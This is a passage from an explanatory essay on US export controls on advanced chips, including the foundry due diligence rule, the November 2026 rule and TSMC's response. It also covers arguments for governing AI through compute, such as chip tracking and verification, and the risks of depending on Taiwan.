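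Moolenaar's account does not suggest that TSMC knew where the dies were going. A foundry receives a design file and a customer's name, and neither has to identify the final user. The red flag for large chips probably did not help, because it required both 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory, while TSMC supplied unpackaged processor dies and memory was added later. However, TSMC had made Huawei's first Ascend processor before the ban, so it might have noticed similarities in the design.

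### January 2025: controlled until shown otherwise

BIS responded with the foundry due diligence rule, which took effect on 16 January 2025. BIS concluded that a customer could misstate a chip's performance and the foundry could not adequately check the claim, and that chips with fewer than 50 billion transistors could exceed the performance limit. A customer could also order a die just below the transistor threshold and have another company package it into a more powerful product.

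BIS therefore based the new rule on facts that are easier to verify. A foundry always knows the process node, and it can check the transistor count with the company that packages the chip. The rule requires a foundry to presume that any logic chip made at 16 or 14 nanometres or below is a controlled AI chip, unless it can overcome that presumption. As CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule* explains, the presumption leads to extra checks even for chips that turn out not to be controlled.

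The easiest way to overcome the presumption is for the chip to come from a designer that BIS trusts. BIS keeps a list of approved designers, which companies apply to join. It also recognises "authorised" designers, which must be headquartered in Taiwan or certain other countries and have no parent company in China. They must give the foundry information about their business, which the foundry passes on to BIS.

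A foundry could also vouch for a chip it had packaged itself outside China. According to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Implements Additional Due Diligence Measures*, the finished product had to contain fewer than 30 billion transistors, or, without high-bandwidth memory, fewer than 35 billion if exported in 2027 and 40 billion from 2029. Alternatively, a packaging company approved by BIS could confirm the count. Because the limit applied to the whole package, a designer could not avoid it by joining several small dies.

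These rules would have made Sophgo's scheme much harder. TSMC could not have vouched for dies it did not package, and Sophgo could not have become an authorised designer because its headquarters were in China. But they let Chinese companies order smaller 7-nanometre chips without a licence.

### Changes in the first half of 2026

On 15 January 2026 BIS relaxed its licensing policy for exports of some AI chips to China. Until then, its default was to refuse licences for Nvidia's H200. Under its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), BIS now reviews applications case by case for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. An exporter may ship to China at most half as many chips of a given model as it ships to customers in the United States. An independent American laboratory must test samples from each shipment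 before the chips leave the country.

The exporter must certify that the sales will not delay American orders or divert foundry capacity from similar or more advanced chips for American users. That is hard to certify while TSMC is short of capacity, because wafers made for China could often have gone to American customers instead. Whether exporters can do so depends on how strictly BIS interprets the requirement.

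The relaxed policy covers only exports from the United States. BIS still presumes that it will refuse a licence to ship the same chips to China from Taiwan or any other country.

The 2025 rule had let eligible designers count as authorised until 13 April 2026 without applying for approved status. In April, BIS's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) moved that date to 31 December, partly because BIS needed more time to process applications. After the new deadline, a designer that has applied can keep its authorised status for only 180 days.

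In January 2025, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for AI chips. The Trump administration announced in May that it would not enforce it. But the foundry rule relied on a worldwide licence requirement that had first appeared in the Diffusion Rule, so a foundry could argue that it no longer had to check its customers. Moolenaar warned BIS about this in August 2026, though as far as the committee knew, TSMC and other foundries were still following the foundry rule.

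In guidance issued on 31 May, BIS had already clarified that companies headquartered in China need a licence for advanced chips even when they operate elsewhere, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026). The requirement therefore also covers chips delivered to a Chinese company's subsidiary in another country.

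### The November 2026 rule

BIS issued a much broader rule in mid-November. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) calls it the first policy response to the scandal involving Jensen Huang, by then Nvidia's former chief executive. Unusually, BIS (2026) announced that the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. The rule took effect on 19 November, before the 60-day public comment period ended.

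Most of BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) concerns chips after they leave the factory. Exporters need a licence to supply a data centre if they know it will give Chinese companies remote access to a large amount of computing power. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts the threshold at a combined TPP of 12 million, or about 760 H200s. Data centres that already provide this much have 90 days to get a licence. Commercial recommender systems, such as those of online shops and social media companies, are exempt.

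Exporters also need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion. Companies with American headquarters or an American parent are exempt if the exporter reports the transaction.

The change to the foundry rule matters most to TSMC. 이 (2026) explains in *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* that designers in China, Russia and other countries of concern, and those whose ultimate parent is there, can no longer overcome the presumption by having the foundry or an approved packaging company vouch for their chips. Designers in the five high-risk countries face the same restriction. According to 이, the aim is to stop Chinese investors from setting up shell companies in Southeast Asia and ordering AI chips with transistor counts kept below the limit.

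| Way to overcome the presumption | For a Chinese designer before 19 November | After |
|---|---|---|
| BIS has approved the designer | Possible on paper, but the list has no mainland Chinese firms | No change |
| The designer counts as authorised | Closed to firms with Chinese headquarters or parents | No change |
| The foundry packages the chip and vouches for it | Open below the transistor limit | Closed |
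| An approved packaging company vouches for it | Open below the transistor limit | Closed |

BIS also formally withdrew the Diffusion Rule, as Moolenaar had suggested. Morrison Foerster notes that BIS kept the worldwide scope of the foreign direct product rule for advanced computing chips, so it still claimed legal authority over TSMC's output.

### TSMC's response

TSMC responded by telling staff to halt affected orders at 16 nanometres and below unless the customer obtained an American licence, according to The Straits Times' *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs* (2026), a Reuters report based on two people familiar with the matter. Chinese designers can generally still order 28- and 40-nanometre chips, provided these do not use high-bandwidth memory or require advanced packaging.

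TSMC's limits on older chips appear stricter than the presumption requires, since the presumption covers only chips made at 16 nanometres or below. But the underlying performance limit applies at any node, and TSMC may not want to risk another case like Sophgo's. Its guidance also calls for closer checks on customers' locations, parent companies, major shareholders, packaging suppliers and shipping routes. These checks also apply to orders placed through subsidiaries and intermediaries, including those in Taiwan, the United States and Europe. TSMC said only that it would comply with the new rules as applicable.

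Samsung also suspended some shipments, though it is not known how many. *美 수출통제 강화에 삼성·TSMC, 중국행 첨단 칩 일부 출하 중단* (박, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that names Baidu's chip unit Kunlun and TikTok's owner ByteDance as Samsung customers. The new rule can also cover phone chips, because designers can no longer avoid the licence requirement by showing that a chip is not for AI. An industry source expected the US government to license consumer phone chips but warned that the delay could seriously disrupt production.

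### One chip, before and after

Suppose a company in Shanghai designs a 7-nanometre AI chip with 25 billion transistors and no high-bandwidth memory. The chip's performance is below the American limit, and the company wants the chips delivered to China.

If the chips were ready to ship in October 2026, TSMC would have first presumed that they were controlled. It could then have packaged them in Taiwan, confirmed that each contained fewer than 30 billion transistors, and shipped them without a licence. A separate source told Reuters that some Chinese AI chip designers still had access to TSMC's 7-nanometre process before 19 November, but Reuters could not verify the arrangements.

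If the company had placed the same order in October and the wafers were still in the fab on 19 November, TSMC would have to hold the chips until BIS granted a licence. The design is the same, but its transistor count no longer avoids the licence requirement. The rule's temporary exemption covers only certain shipments that were already on their way.

The company seems unlikely to get that licence. Under the policy published in January, BIS by default refuses to license shipments of controlled AI chips from Taiwan to China. It reviews shipments of Nvidia's H200 from the United States case by case, even though that chip is more powerful. On paper, the Shanghai company may therefore find it easier to buy an H200 than to have TSMC make its own chip. It could redesign the chip for 28 nanometres, but the transistors would be much larger and the chip slower and less efficient.

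### Taiwan and China

Taiwan's export law has had a smaller role. In June 2025 the government added Huawei and SMIC to a list of companies that Taiwanese exporters need a permit to supply. A year later, exporting AI chips to China without authorisation was still not a crime in Taiwan, though a tighter law was under discussion. A proposal for criminal penalties followed in the autumn. Without such penalties, a Taiwanese reseller had less to fear from Taiwan's authorities than TSMC had from BIS, which gave TSMC another reason to check its intermediaries.

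China objected to the November rule immediately. Its foreign ministry called the restrictions "typical economic coercion" and "long-arm jurisdiction", according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). "Long-arm jurisdiction" is a fairly accurate description of the foreign direct product rule, which BIS uses to regulate sales between companies outside the United States. Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) reports that the commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if Washington persisted. The ministry did not say what they would be. *China warns US of countermeasures over AI chip curbs* (Stanciuc, 2026) notes that the warning came days before a summit between Xi Jinping and Donald Trump.

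## 2018 to 2026: what AI governance writers built on this history, and the objections

The officials who wrote these rules wanted to keep advanced chips out of China. Over the same years, researchers developed a broader idea called compute governance ("compute" is short for computing power). They argued that governments could steer or limit AI development by controlling or monitoring the chips it runs on. The idea depends heavily on chipmaking being concentrated at TSMC and a few other companies.

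### From dependence to control

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) credits Tim Hwang, writing in 2018, as one of the first to see how much compute mattered for governing AI. In 2021 the US government was more worried about losing its supply of chips. A White House report that year described the country as "heavily dependent on a single company" for leading-edge chips, according to The Wire China's *The Titan of Taiwan* (2021). The report estimated that a disruption at Taiwan's foundries could cost electronics makers nearly $500 billion in revenue.

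Miller's *Chip War* came out in October 2022, days before the first controls on AI chips. In a passage quoted in Energy Skeptic's *Book review of “Chip War” and the Fragility of microchips*, he argues that AI is short of processing power, not data, and so rejects the saying that data is the new oil. Many countries sell oil, but producing computing power depends on "a series of choke points", which are tools, chemicals and software made by a handful of companies, and sometimes by only one. Mal Warwick on Books quotes him as saying that the United States still has a "stranglehold" on chips, though a dangerously weakened one.

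Miller is writing about rivalry between states, and his argument would hold even if AI posed no danger of its own. Sastry and colleagues, 19 authors from OpenAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI and several universities, apply the same facts to AI safety. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Training the most capable AI models takes very large amounts of compute, and therefore thousands of AI chips.
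2. These chips are detectable. They sit in large data centres that use a lot of power. The authors cite an estimate that only about 140 data centres of the largest class existed in 2023.
3. They are excludable. Whoever holds a chip can stop others from using it, whereas nobody can take back a published algorithm.
4. They are quantifiable. An inspector can count chips and measure their performance.
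5. Very few companies can make them.
6. So if a government wants to govern AI through its inputs, compute is a better place to start than data, algorithms or talent.

The authors regard concentration as a key reason the other properties are useful in practice. When there are few manufacturers, a government can count chips at the source and block a sale before the chips spread. They cite *Chip War* to show that EUV machines took decades and billions of dollars to develop, which makes it hard for new suppliers to enter the market.

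Their conclusion is conditional, and they disagree among themselves about which policies would be wise. The options include an international chip registry, limits on how many chips can work together, and a requirement that several parties approve a very large training run. They also warn that such measures could threaten privacy and help governments entrench themselves.

One attraction of regulating AI chips is that a government could in principle leave almost all other computing alone. Sastry and colleagues estimate that in 2022, AI chips for data centres made up less than 1 percent of high-end chips and about one in 400,000 of all chips. Singling them out is harder at the foundry, where the same machines make AI chips and phone processors. The American rule of 2025 had to start by presuming that every logic chip below a certain node was controlled.

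### Denying chips and verifying an agreement

A government can use this concentration to deny chips to a rival without the rival's consent, as the United States does with China. This succeeds if the rival stays behind. Governments could also use the concentration to verify an agreement that limits AI development everywhere, including in their own countries. They would all have to consent, and the agreement would fail if anyone could secretly collect enough chips to break it.

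Peter Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks from AI. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) asks whether governments could still stop AI development if they came to think it was too dangerous. He considers a plan in which states would ban training runs above a certain amount of compute and move all large clusters of AI chips into monitored data centres. They would track chip production so that new chips went only to those data centres, and let other states check that they were complying. People could keep using existing models that were not catastrophically dangerous.

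TSMC matters most for tracking chip production. A few fabs make virtually all high-end AI chips, so inspectors would have few places to watch. Barnett also considers new chips much easier to track than chips already sold. He calls the concentrated supply chain a "governance asset" and wants governments to preserve it, partly through export controls on chipmaking equipment. At a minimum, he would allow exports of that equipment only to countries likely to accept inspections later. He doubts that anyone will soon find a way to make AI chips without enormous fabs, and cites Miller on how slowly new manufacturing processes mature.

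Policies that help with denial can make verification harder. Barnett wants governments to limit sales to small buyers and encourage them to rent computing power remotely, because the chips then stay in a few large data centres, but American export controls restrict remote access for Chinese companies. Equipment controls create a similar conflict, because Barnett's agreement would need China's signature, and China has less reason to sign if it thinks the purpose is to keep it behind. Inspectors would also need access to SMIC's fabs, which neither TSMC nor the United States controls.

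Barnett acknowledges that major powers are unlikely to accept such inspections today. He points out that the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to intrusive monitoring of nuclear sites despite their deep distrust.

The technology is not ready either. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) assesses 20 ways to monitor or restrict chips. Governments can already use physical inspections, power monitoring and export controls. But a treaty would also need tools such as tamper-resistant meters inside the chips, which still require research. Ansari cites an estimate that developing them would take 18 months to four years, and that they would take another four years to become widespread. If work had begun when the paper appeared in April 2026, the meters would come into wide use sometime between late 2031 and the spring of 2034. Governments need chip manufacturing to stay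 concentrated until then, because it is much easier to make a few manufacturers install meters than many.

### Other companies in the chain

AI chips depend on many companies besides TSMC, including ASML, the makers of high-bandwidth memory and American toolmakers. Two Japanese companies, JSR and Shin-Etsu, have 75 percent of the market for the light-sensitive chemicals used in lithography, according to IMD's *The AI productivity illusion*. The US government's legal claim over TSMC's output also rests on American technology further up the chain. Calling TSMC the root of the AI supply chain would therefore overstate its place.

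EUV machines are probably a better chokepoint than AI chips for denying China technology, because a smuggler can carry chips in a suitcase. In Noahpinion's *Chris Miller, historian and author of "Chip War"*, Miller puts the chance of China buying EUV machines through third countries at close to zero. ASML makes only dozens of its advanced machines a year, for a handful of customers. Moving one takes several aircraft, and ASML's staff must be on site to keep it running.

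The fab is a better place for verification than its suppliers because inspectors can count the wafers that leave it and follow them to the packaging plant. ASML may know where every EUV machine is, but it can't work out from this how many AI chips each machine has helped to make. Memory shipments could provide a second check on the count.

The other chokepoints therefore give regulators more places to act, but they also involve more governments. *Chips and Chokepoints* (Regan, 2026) describes a February 2026 lecture in which Miller said that no country can make even a moderately advanced chip alone. A government that wants to control the supply needs other governments' cooperation or, like the United States, a way to compel it.

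### Chinese self-sufficiency

Denying China advanced chips may also backfire by giving it more reason to make its own. The United States could eventually lose both China as a customer and the chokepoint. Sastry and colleagues think a separate Chinese supply chain would be extremely hard to build, but they take the risk seriously because it would leave governments less able to govern AI through compute.

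Miller told Noahpinion that the objection gets the chronology backward. Chinese leaders had called for less dependence on the United States since at least 2014 and were spending billions of dollars a year to achieve it before the controls. He said nobody had explained to his satisfaction why the controls would make that spending more effective.

This answer is stronger for the Chinese government than for Chinese companies. A designer that could order from TSMC had little reason to use SMIC. Once TSMC has to refuse the order, SMIC can expect to get it, and a busier fab has lower costs and usually better yields, benefits that subsidies do not easily provide without paying customers. Miller partly accepts this, since he said that American policy was in a "sweet spot" while China was still spending billions on American chips and so funding American companies. But he did not think this justified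 selling China much better chips. When Donald Trump decided to allow sales of Nvidia's H200, Miller (2025) argued that China's access to advanced chips would put national security and the American AI industry at risk.

Ansari cites a game-theoretic model by Yoon and colleagues in which very strict controls speed up the rival's own innovation and very loose controls are easy for the rival to evade. The model supports moderate controls, but it can't be used to tell whether the actual controls are too strict.

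People with direct knowledge of the industry disagree about the results of export controls so far. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said that China was "nanoseconds behind" in chipmaking. Chris McGuire, a former official, rejected this in ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment* and argued that Huawei cannot catch Nvidia. Neither was a neutral observer, since Huang wanted to sell chips to China and McGuire had worked on technology and national security in the Biden White House. SMIC's lack of EUV machines makes McGuire's position more plausible for now. But TSMC needed about three decades to reach the lead, so a few years of controls cannot show whether they will help a Chinese competitor in the long run.

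### Chips that already exist

A control at the foundry affects only chips that the foundry has yet to deliver, not chips that smugglers have already moved or that a company rents in another country. Barnett worries especially about smuggled chips, because they may leave no financial or supply-chain records for investigators to follow.

He replies that most AI computing power is still in relatively few large data centres, which governments could find. He also wants new chips to report their location and to stop working if they cannot. Existing chips would lack this feature, but their share of the total should shrink. If the world's stock of AI computing power doubled every year, today's chips would make up half of it after one year and an eighth after three, even if all of them still worked.

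That is reassuring for a government that wants to keep a rival behind, because the rival's old chips become a smaller share of the world's computing power as everyone else buys new ones. It is much less reassuring for an agreement, because an eighth of the world's computing power could be more than enough to train a dangerous model. Barnett stresses that the absolute number of untracked chips matters even when their share is small. Old chips also become more useful as algorithms improve.

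### Algorithmic progress

Researchers keep finding ways to train a model of a given ability with less compute. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, puts the gain at about 400 percent a year, which makes the same compute about five times as effective.

Suppose a model takes 10,000 chips to train today. With the same type of chip and the same training time, the number needed for an equally capable model falls as follows.

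| Reduction in compute each year | After one year | After two years | After three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 3,333 | 1,111 | 370 |
| 5 times | 2,000 | 400 | 80 |
| 10 times | 1,000 | 100 | 10 |
| 60 times | 167 | 3 | less than 1 |

Inspectors might find a cluster of 370 chips, but they would be very unlikely to find ten, which would fit in a couple of servers. Nobody knows whether the faster rates can last for three years, but even the slowest rate would force governments to keep lowering any limit based on training compute.

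Developers may also be able to spread a training run over many small sites. According to Ansari, start-ups have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns) across continents, and one project's machines synchronised only once every 38 minutes. These models were well short of the frontier, but a limit on the size of each cluster does little if developers can combine several permitted clusters.

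Sastry and colleagues reply that the most capable models will keep needing more compute, even as a given level of ability gets cheaper to reach. As long as more compute produces better models, a few developers with very large clusters will stay ahead, and governments can regulate those developers.

This reply works well for denial, where the aim is to stay ahead of a rival, but less well for an agreement to prevent dangerous AI. A model that can help someone make a biological weapon is still dangerous even if a better model exists elsewhere. Sastry and colleagues recommend using the most powerful, governable compute to prepare defences before such abilities spread, which assumes that defenders can move quickly enough.

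Barnett would restrict research as well as chips. He thinks governments would probably have to limit work on more efficient algorithms if they wanted to hold AI back for more than a few months. Relatively few people can advance frontier AI research, so officials could track them and interview them about their work. But he acknowledges that this would be far less effective if AI systems could do the research, and that controlling AI through compute would probably become infeasible if a single consumer graphics chip could train a catastrophically dangerous model.

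Ball prefers to regulate AI companies, through private bodies authorised by the government. This avoids revising a compute limit every year. But companies would join voluntarily, and it is hard to see how the arrangement would let the United States check on a Chinese laboratory.

### Dependence on Taiwan

The concentration that helps regulators also exposes AI development to war, blockade or natural disaster in Taiwan. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The War Over the World's Most Critical Technology*, Miller says that losing Taiwan's chips would cause the worst manufacturing disruption since the Great Depression. He expects that losses would reach several trillion dollars and that replacing the capacity would take years, because chipmaking tools are scarce and themselves contain chips. His 2026 lecture also covered the risk of a devastating earthquake.

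Even people who want to slow AI down have reason to fear a war over Taiwan, which could stop the production of most new chips. Existing chips would still work, and the war could end any chance of an agreement about them. Barnett expects a war between the United States and China to make negotiations infeasible and increase the pressure to develop AI for military use.

The Baker Institute's *Silicon Hegemon* considers whether Beijing could take control of Taiwan's chip industry through coercion rather than invasion. The fabs might survive, but Beijing would have a say in who got the chips. Production would probably suffer anyway, because American, Dutch and Japanese suppliers could respond by withholding parts and engineers.

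The Hoover Institution recommends moving a realistic share of chipmaking to the United States as part of an "insurance policy". Miller also calls the current geographic concentration dangerous, while Barnett wants to keep the supply chain concentrated. These positions are more compatible than they sound, because a TSMC fab in Arizona reduces dependence on Taiwan without adding another company and gives inspectors only one more site to visit. Verification would become much harder if fabs spread to countries that would refuse inspection.

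Some Taiwanese leaders believe that the chip industry protects the island because China needs Taiwan's chips and so has a reason not to attack. This idea is known as the "silicon shield". According to strategy+business, the Taiwanese government likes to think of the industry as a sort of nuclear deterrent. Others worry that TSMC gives China a reason to take Taiwan. Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, answered that a war would inevitably destroy the fabs or leave them unusable (Hsu 2022).

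Liu's answer implies that China would gain little by seizing TSMC, but it does not show that China would be unwilling to lose the fabs. Miller hopes the shield works but doubts it. He compares faith in it to Germany's belief that the gas trade would make Russia more peaceful, when Russia was willing to ruin its gas industry. He thinks Taiwan would do better to strengthen its defences.

American export controls probably weaken the shield too. Each Chinese order that TSMC has to refuse leaves China with less to lose, although Chinese factories still need Taiwanese chips for the phones and computers they assemble for foreign companies. The United States would also have much to lose, and Miller expects chips to be part of any president's decision about defending Taiwan, but he notes that the American commitment to Taiwan began before the chip was invented.

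### Chang's own view

Chang favoured technology controls on China well before the current dispute. In 2007 SEMI's interviewer asked him whether Taiwan should allow its chip technology to go to China. He cited the Wassenaar Arrangement, under which member countries restrict exports with military uses, and called the United States its strictest member. He said Taiwan's standards should "perhaps" be as strict.

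In December 2022, Chang told guests at TSMC's Arizona site that globalisation and free trade were "almost dead", according to Fortune (2022). When he appeared with Miller in Taipei the following March, he said globalisation was dead in the chip industry. He said "I agree with that" about the embargo on China and the Entity List, as Techzine's *TSMC founder supports US China strategy* reports. He also said "I might say I support it" about the American effort to slow China's chip development, according to a Straits Times article on Magzter.

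He disagreed with parts of Washington's policy. The Taipei Times (2023) reported that at the same event he estimated that China was six years behind Taiwan in advanced chipmaking, but could not see what the United States hoped to achieve by moving production home. He said the defence industry needed very few chips, and that making chips in America might cost twice as much as in Taiwan. He also complained that Washington had left Taiwan off its list of friendly places to make chips because it considered the island dangerous, and called this "Taiwan's dilemma".

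Twice the cost sounds high. Miller told Noahpinion that tools account for about 70 percent of the cost of a cutting-edge fab and cost the same everywhere, so the remaining costs would have to more than quadruple to double the total. But Chang was also thinking of how much work a fab gets out of its tools. He said that if one breaks at 1 a.m. in Taiwan, staff replace it by 2 a.m., while staff at an American fab wait until the next day.

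Chang thus wanted to slow China down while keeping most advanced production in Taiwan, which also suited the company he had founded. He acknowledged a downside in October 2023, when he told the Asia Society in New York that tensions between the United States and China would slow the whole chip industry, the Taipei Times (2023) reported.
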